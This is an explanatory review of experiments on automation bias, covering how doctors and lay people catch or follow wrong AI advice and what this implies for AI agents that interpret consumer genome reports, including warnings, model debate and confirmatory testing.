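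At home, users can take as much time as they want. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099), and among those who saw only an AI's explanation, slower people tended to be less accurate. People may have taken longer over claims they found harder, so this does not prove that extra time is useless. Extra time helps only genome users who have some reason to start checking, but they can use it in ways the experiments did not offer, such as asking a relative about a diagnosis or arranging a confirmatory test.

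Most experiments gave participants a reason to evaluate an AI's answer by asking whether it was accurate or valid. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that people who use an AI to get something done are usually not trying to evaluate it. All 18 studies in its main table examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked its answers and two whether they were sceptical of them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources. People may overstate how often they do this, and someone who checks can still miss an error.

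The biggest difference between these experiments and a genome report is that people know more about everyday illness than about genetics. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that people without any help chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time. Most adults have had heartburn and looked after someone with a fever, so they can compare a chatbot's answer with their own experience. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of a *PALB2* variant. The catch rate for errors that take knowledge of genetics to recognise is therefore likely to be lower than the 58% that Denecke and Gabarron's participants achieved. Errors in arithmetic or family history may be an exception, because users can check those against what they already know.

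It is also unclear whether people catch false alarms as readily as false reassurance. The heartburn and headache answers were both falsely reassuring, but overstating the risk from a single variant would be a false alarm. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes lay people as very risk-averse when they decide without help, which would make them more likely to reject false reassurance than to question a warning. But participants in all four of Bean and colleagues' groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. An experiment with genetic results would need to include both kinds of error.

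## Experiments with doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Wrong advice from a computer misleads doctors, even though they know far more medicine than lay users. Lay users of a genome agent might do at least as badly, but the experiments with doctors don't establish that, because none of them used genome reports. One large experiment gave wrong AI advice to both doctors and lay people. The lay people lost far more accuracy, but the two groups had different tasks.

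### Acting on false alarms and missing real problems

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, such as accepting a false estimate of a 70% cancer risk. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as taking "no harmful variants found" to mean there is no risk even though several relatives have had the disease.

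Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was unsafe for that patient. The software correctly warned about the unsafe drug for three patients, gave no warnings for another three, and for the last three missed the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one.

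Without warnings, students missed the unsafe drug 49% of the time. Correct warnings cut this to 8%, while the faulty software raised it to 78%. The false warning also led students to withhold the safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% without warnings.

The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them in the drug reference built into the software. OpenAI similarly advises users to verify important information, but that advice may not protect them much either. Students may also have felt that withholding a drug was the cautious choice. Believing a false cancer warning can likewise feel safer than doubting it.

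Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. Counting how many users click through to ClinVar would therefore overestimate how many catch errors.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would have been wrong 40% of the time without the advice would be wrong about 50% of the time with it. Workload, time pressure, trust in the system and experience with the task all affected the size of the increase.

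### Does experience protect doctors?

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists thought came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

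*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested only false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with AI |
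|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram experiment had only five such radiologists, with more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Its figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the drop in accuracy is the loss of useful help. *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

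Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. This resembles a lay user accepting an agent's claim that a variant is more likely to cause disease than the evidence suggests.

A doctor can also judge a finding correctly and still act on a wrong risk estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees put the image in the right category, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. This is the closest parallel to an agent exaggerating the risk from a single variant. A lay user could confirm the variant's classification on ClinVar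 and still base a decision on the agent's exaggerated percentage.

Explanations of an AI model's predictions did little to help doctors in an experiment with 457 US hospital clinicians, published in JAMA in 2023. Without AI, the clinicians correctly diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with image-based explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

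### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

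Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each case with wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

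All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, only that it was not enough. The trial also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the same research group's later test of a nudge to make doctors more careful.

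People may not be able to tell when AI advice has made their answers worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 185 second-year medical students who attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then ranked possible diagnoses for one case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students seemed to know that the AI had changed their answer but not whether the change was an improvement. The study had no group that reconsidered the case without a chatbot, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with AI.

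### When deferring to the AI is the better choice

In a 2026 reply, Zwaan and colleagues argue that how much a doctor should defer to an AI depends on which of them is more accurate and whether they make different mistakes. Someone who follows a more accurate system will sometimes adopt its errors but still make fewer errors overall.

*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) reports an experiment in which 26 British general practitioners each chose drugs for 20 invented patients, before and after seeing computer advice that was right 70% of the time. After seeing the advice, the doctors changed a wrong choice to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right choice to a wrong one in 5.2%. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They showed automation bias, but they would have been right 70% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

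Doctors also underused a language model in a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the trial's 50 doctors, those with access to the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The case for deferring to language models has probably become stronger since then. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, information gathering and the choice of tests among the tasks on which they reportedly outperform doctors.

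The same argument applies to lay users, and the catch rate and false rejection rate make it precise. Let *a* be the share of the agent's claims that are right, *c* the user's catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. If every rejected error leads to the right answer, and all mistakes are equally costly, overruling the agent reduces errors only when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*

Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected 58% of wrong claims and 14% of right ones. A user who did the same with 100 claims, of which 90 were right, would catch 5.8 of the 10 errors but reject 12.6 correct claims, so the number of mistakes would rise from 10 to about 17. If only 70 of the claims were right, the same user would reduce the mistakes from 30 to about 22. At these rejection rates, the user's review reduces mistakes only if the agent is right less than about 81% of the time.

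People who doubt a claim about their genome can usually check it before accepting or rejecting it. Someone who doubts a rare *BRCA1* finding, for example, can order a confirmatory test, which gives the right answer whether or not the doubt was justified. If it wasn't, they have paid for a test and waited some weeks, which is far less harmful than unnecessary surgery or missed screening. Users can therefore question many correct claims without serious harm, provided they take their doubts to a laboratory or a specialist instead of dismissing the finding.

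Whether people and AI make different mistakes matters just as much. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 cases in 100 and a doctor working alone is wrong on 25. If the doctor's 25 include all 10 of the AI's, the doctor can't correct any of them, but if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the doctor would have been right on seven or eight of the 10. A lay user can't check the agent's figure for a variant's penetrance, because they have only a guess to compare it with. But they may know, for example, that their mother had ovarian cancer at 45, and an agent that never asked about family history is most likely to go wrong in cases where that history matters.

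### Do lay users do worse than doctors?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) most directly tested whether findings about doctors also apply to lay users. In the study, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI model gave each participant 10 right answers and two wrong ones. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The language model GPT-4V wrote some of the explanations, and these supported the answer even when it was wrong.

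AI advice with a written explanation raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Without an explanation, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6, so explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases. Advice with an explanation still raised accuracy by 7.7 points overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, its advice would lower their accuracy once it was right less than about 61% of the time. o3 Deep Research fell below that level when it had to classify variants without ClinVar.

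The 153 primary care doctors in the study barely lost any accuracy when the AI was wrong. Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explains the difference by saying that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. This is the best argument for expecting lay users to do worse than doctors. A doctor who thinks a rash looks like Lyme disease has a reason to question a different diagnosis from an AI, but a lay user who reads that a *PALB2* variant carries a 70% risk has no figure of their own to compare it with. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, lay people were only slightly better than chance at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions, even for common illnesses.

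The comparison exaggerates how well the doctors resisted wrong advice. They had to name the skin disease from a photograph, with no list of options, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were very few right answers that wrong advice could change. They also ignored much of the good advice. With AI, their first answer was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right in about four cases out of five. Such a high false rejection rate can also keep doctors from being misled.

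A fairer comparison is between the doctors and 320 medical students who did the same task. When the AI was wrong, the students were about 7 percentage points more likely than the doctors to give no right answers, after adjustment. Expertise therefore seems to protect people, though by less than the contrast between doctors and lay people suggests. The lay people who deferred most to the AI had also been the least accurate without it (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Deferring was probably more sensible for them, since the AI was right 83% of the time. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, similarly attributes the lay people's improvement to their reliance on a very good model.

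### Limits of the comparison

The experiments with doctors are weaker evidence about lay users because the doctors worked under time pressure. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and Goddard and colleagues list time constraints among the factors that affect automation bias. Someone reading about their own genome has no such deadline, but the extra time helps only if they have begun to doubt the report.

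Researchers also plant errors more often than good systems make them. The AI advice was wrong in half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan and for 30% of the mammograms after the first 10. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score on a case by 28 points but occurs in only 5% of cases, the average loss across all cases is 1.4 points. This objection is weaker for consumer array files, where false positives for rare pathogenic variants are so common.

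Evidence from ordinary practice is more encouraging than the experiments, but it is thin. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs. But many doctors read heart tracings routinely, and people outside genetics have no such practice at checking a penetrance estimate.

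*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors with the chatbot therefore probably didn't copy its assessments wholesale, but we can't tell from the notes whether they would have caught a serious error.

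Lay users can also ask a doctor, but a doctor who reads the agent's report first may be less able to correct it. Xu and colleagues varied whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own. When written explanations came first, the share of doctors who got no right answers on the cases where the AI was wrong rose by 19 percentage points. A patient who starts an appointment by showing the doctor an agent's well-written report puts the doctor in the same position. The doctor may judge the result more independently if the patient first describes the variant, the type of test and the family history, then shows the agent's conclusion.

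## Trials of ways to help people check AI advice

Researchers have tried to help people check AI advice with warnings, lessons and a second AI model that argues against the first. The trials of warnings and lessons mostly measured trust or knowledge, not whether lay people caught more wrong answers. Experiments with a second model did measure this, and the gains were small or uneven. None of them used genome reports. It may work better to change the report or the steps that follow it, so that less depends on the user's judgement.

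### Warnings and confidence signals

Chatbots often show a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the short disclaimer alone or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card described one risk, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the answer. Some participants also read why models make such mistakes. Everyone then viewed the same five ChatGPT conversations, on topics such as diabetes and arthritis.

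Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, while explaining the causes made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 in the card group and 3.97 in the disclaimer group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants to tell right answers from wrong ones, which people can do well without feeling confident.

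A general warning gives users no reason to doubt one claim more than another. If it leads them to reject more of everything, they may end up worse off. In the earlier example, the user's checking raised the number of mistakes from 10 per 100 claims to about 17. If a warning made that user 10 percentage points more likely to reject both right and wrong claims, the number would rise to about 25.

A warning about a particular finding could be more useful, because it would direct the user's doubts to the claims most likely to be wrong. For example, software could flag any very rare variant that comes from an array and explain that most such results are false. It could do this automatically by reading the file type and looking up the variant's frequency.

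Confidence scores could also help people identify doubtful claims, but only if the scores were accurate, and o3 Deep Research's were not calibrated. A score can be high even when the file itself is wrong.

In June 2026, the research group that tested AI-trained doctors in Pakistan followed up with a trial of nudges on 72 doctors. A nudge to think again is most useful to someone who knows enough to reach a different answer, and lay users seldom know enough about a rare variant. A nudge that works well for doctors would therefore still need a separate trial with lay users.

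### Teaching people about their own risk

AYA-RISE is a chatbot for people aged 12 to 24 with an inherited condition that raises their risk of cancer. People wrote everything it tells users, according to BiotechHunter's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

In a small pilot by Kamihara and colleagues, 20% of participants correctly reported their lifetime cancer risk before a clinic visit, and 90% did so after the visit and using the chatbot. The share who correctly reported their risk of cancer by age 30 rose from 40% to 60%. The pilot had no comparison group, so the clinic visit may explain much of the improvement. In the 2026 trial of 106 young people, AYA-RISE improved one kind of knowledge, but the trial did not test whether participants could detect errors.

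A larger trial compared a programme called Know Your Risk with conventional genetic counselling for 866 women at elevated risk of breast cancer. Women in the programme watched online videos, had direct access to genetic testing and chose whether to see a counsellor afterwards. *Knowledge of cancer genetics and attitudes about genetic counseling and testing* reports average knowledge scores of 8.66 out of 12 for the programme and 8.56 for conventional counselling, up from 6.87 at the start. The programme was also no worse at giving women an accurate idea of their risk.

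This kind of teaching could help people catch an error that contradicts what they have learned. Someone told at a clinic that their lifetime cancer risk is about 40% has good reason to question an agent that reports 90%. But many people who give a consumer DNA file to an agent have never had a clinical assessment and have no such figure to compare. They would probably benefit more from learning what to ask about a report, such as whether the file came from an array and whether the carriers in a cited study came from affected families.

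### Questioning a model and checking its answer

Researchers who study "scalable oversight" look for ways to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. In an early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people consult a language model before answering difficult questions. They did better than the model alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Participants may have done well just by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. A lay user can answer from their own knowledge about family history, but not about the penetrance of a rare variant.

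Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, before and after questioning GPT-3.5. All received tips on how to cross-examine the model, and half first read its arguments for both options.

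Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting them all. Each participant had one question that the model had initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, the participant had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. The overall score implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, these rejections lowered accuracy more than the corrections raised it.

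Reading arguments for both options made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Telling people about a possible bonus made no significant difference either. Participants with better numeracy tended to score higher (correlation of 0.25), but numeracy did not predict any of the main outcomes in the fuller analyses.

The second experiment gave people web access and more time, as a careful user would have at home. The participants were 106 freelancers, who earned at least $17.50 for each of 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong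 ones.

So extra time and web access may not be enough for lay users to catch an agent's errors. But the researchers had reworded many questions so that participants could not find the answers by searching for the exact text. Looking up a variant's class on ClinVar is easier than answering such questions, but finding a suitable penetrance figure is much like answering them.

### Letting two models argue

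In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. So is a lay user of a genome agent.

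Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. This made the judges less accurate, because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. More persuasive debaters, by contrast, made judges more accurate, but the debaters had a source text that the judges could not see.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics, including organ printing and nuclear fusion. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People made 507 judgements across several versions of the experiment.

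People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so the final scores differ by less than the changes do. Combining several people's answers after a debate, with more weight for confident ones, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time. Someone reading a genome report alone doesn't have a group like this to consult, although relatives might help.

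| Help with judging | Accuracy with this help | Accuracy from always accepting the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues: questioning GPT-3.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues: the same, after reading arguments for both options | 73% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues: GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues: the same, with a list of points to check | 73% | 75% |
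| Carro and colleagues: one adviser | 48.8% | 50% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 57.6% | No single answer to accept |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a weighted vote | 65.3% | No single answer to accept |

The adviser in the experiment by Carro and colleagues argued for a false statement half the time. A genome agent is usually right more often than that, so debate could help its users less, because it would also give them a well-argued case against many correct claims. An accuracy of 57.6% on unfamiliar topics is too low to rely on for a decision about surgery.

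People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right after a debate than in some of the experiments on health advice. In the debate and group discussion experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A user who still feels unsure after reading both sides would do well to ask a specialist.

A third model could also judge the debate, but results for AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results when a critic argued about a stronger model's answer and a weaker model judged it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned personas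 were right about 78.5% of COVID-19 claims after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. A user who relies on an AI judge still has to decide whether to accept its verdict.

These experiments included questions on medicine and COVID-19, but apparently none on interpreting a person's genetic variants. Debate seems best suited to catching errors when the evidence favours one of two stated claims. For instance, one model could argue that the *BRCA1* variant R1699Q carries a 70% risk of breast cancer and another that the risk is 24%. The second could cite the figure for that variant and explain why the 70% figure for the whole gene does not apply. A lay user might follow this argument even if they could not have come up with it themselves.

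A debate can't confirm that the user has the variant, because both models read the same file. One model could suggest a confirmatory test. The models also can't supply a family history the user hasn't given them.

### Changing the report instead of training the reader

A check can fail because it passes a false claim or because the person carries it out incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often each happens. Suppose checking ClinVar would miss 10% of an agent's wrong classifications because ClinVar is wrong too, and users look up the wrong record or misread the right one 20% of the time. Users who always checked would catch at least 70% of the wrong classifications. If software did the lookup without mistakes, they would catch 90%.

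A fixed database query does this better than a model's memory, and the trial of PRISM found that it also does this better than a general web search. A report could also show the date of each classification and link to the exact record. This would help a user notice old information, but a recent classification can still be wrong.

Other changes could address different errors. The suggestions in this table are based on how each error arises, and most have not been tested with lay users.

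| Error in the report | Change that could help | What the user would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The variant is not there | Withhold the risk estimate until a laboratory confirms the variant | Take the confirmatory test |
| The class is out of date | Query ClinVar directly and show the date | Repeat the query from time to time |
| The penetrance is too high | Use a reviewed figure for that variant, if there is one | Ask a specialist if there isn't |
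| A relative risk passes for an absolute one | Require a count out of 100, with a baseline | Check that the baseline fits them |
| Context is missing | Ask about age, sex and relatives before giving a risk | Answer accurately |
| The test missed a harmful variant | State what the test covered, and base referrals on family history too | Seek clinical testing despite a reassuring report |

Counts out of 100 help because they require the agent to choose a baseline. In the earlier example of the rare array finding, a report could tell the user that about 13 in 100 people with this result get the disease, compared with 10 in 100 people without it. It could add that the risk is about 28 in 100 if a laboratory confirms the variant and 10 in 100 if it does not. Giving both of these risks is more useful than giving a single figure because the user can see that the next step is to find out whether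 a laboratory confirms the variant.

However, a clear format can't correct a wrong number. "70 out of 100" is as easy to understand as "13 out of 100", and a lay user may find it just as convincing. A range can also be too narrow if the agent takes all its figures from studies of affected families.

Confirmatory tests depend least on the user's knowledge. In the same example, the array flagged 5,990 people, 990 of whom carried the variant. If all 5,990 took an accurate test before acting, about 5,000 would learn that they did not have the variant, even if they did not understand why the array was wrong. This would take about six tests for each carrier. The test would not correct a wrong classification of the variant or an inflated penetrance figure, so some confirmed carriers would still need a specialist to interpret the result.

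### Referral and accredited interpretation

According to NSGC's summary of *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*, Finlayson and Rehm (2026) start from the study in which o3 Deep Research helped to diagnose about 4.8% of previously unsolved cases. They expect more patients with rare diseases to reanalyse their own genomes, because patients can use general-purpose AI themselves. They call for ways to protect privacy, share data and have accredited services interpret what patients find, so that routine genetic care can use the findings safely.

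Under this proposal, patients would look for possible explanations and professionals would decide what those explanations mean. This fits the evidence that lay people are poor at telling convincing wrong answers from right ones. NSGC's summary refers to "minimal expert input", but specialists in the study reviewed every candidate, so the study is better evidence for AI with expert review than for patients working alone.

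The review would take a lot of work. Even with only one proposal per case, specialists in that study had to assess about 21 proposals for every confirmed diagnosis. That may be worthwhile for someone who has been ill for years without a diagnosis, but it is harder to justify for healthy people with array files. An accredited service would also have to charge someone for this work, and people who couldn't pay would have only the agent's interpretation.

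Many adolescents and young adults with cancer already do not receive recommended genetic counselling and testing, according to the National Cancer Institute. If healthy people with false positives took up more of the limited appointments, these patients might wait longer.

Testing first and offering counselling afterwards can save appointments. In the array example, only the 990 people with a confirmed variant would then need an appointment to discuss it, instead of all 5,990. Know Your Risk supports part of this approach, since women who had direct access to testing and a choice about counselling afterwards understood their risk as well as those who had conventional counselling. But it did not involve false alarms from an AI agent, and its participants had already been screened for breast cancer risk.

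Chatbots might also help people reach the right service. *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* reports a randomised trial and supports wider use of chatbots to find people at risk of inherited cancer. It also cites a review of six studies in which about 37% of people completed a chatbot's cancer risk assessment, although the rate varied widely. A referral system that relied on chatbots alone could therefore miss many of the people it was meant to help.

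Accredited interpretation would also do little for people whose agent wrongly reports that they have no harmful variant, because they would have no finding to send for review. To help them, a service would have to accept people because of their symptoms or family history, whatever the agent reported.
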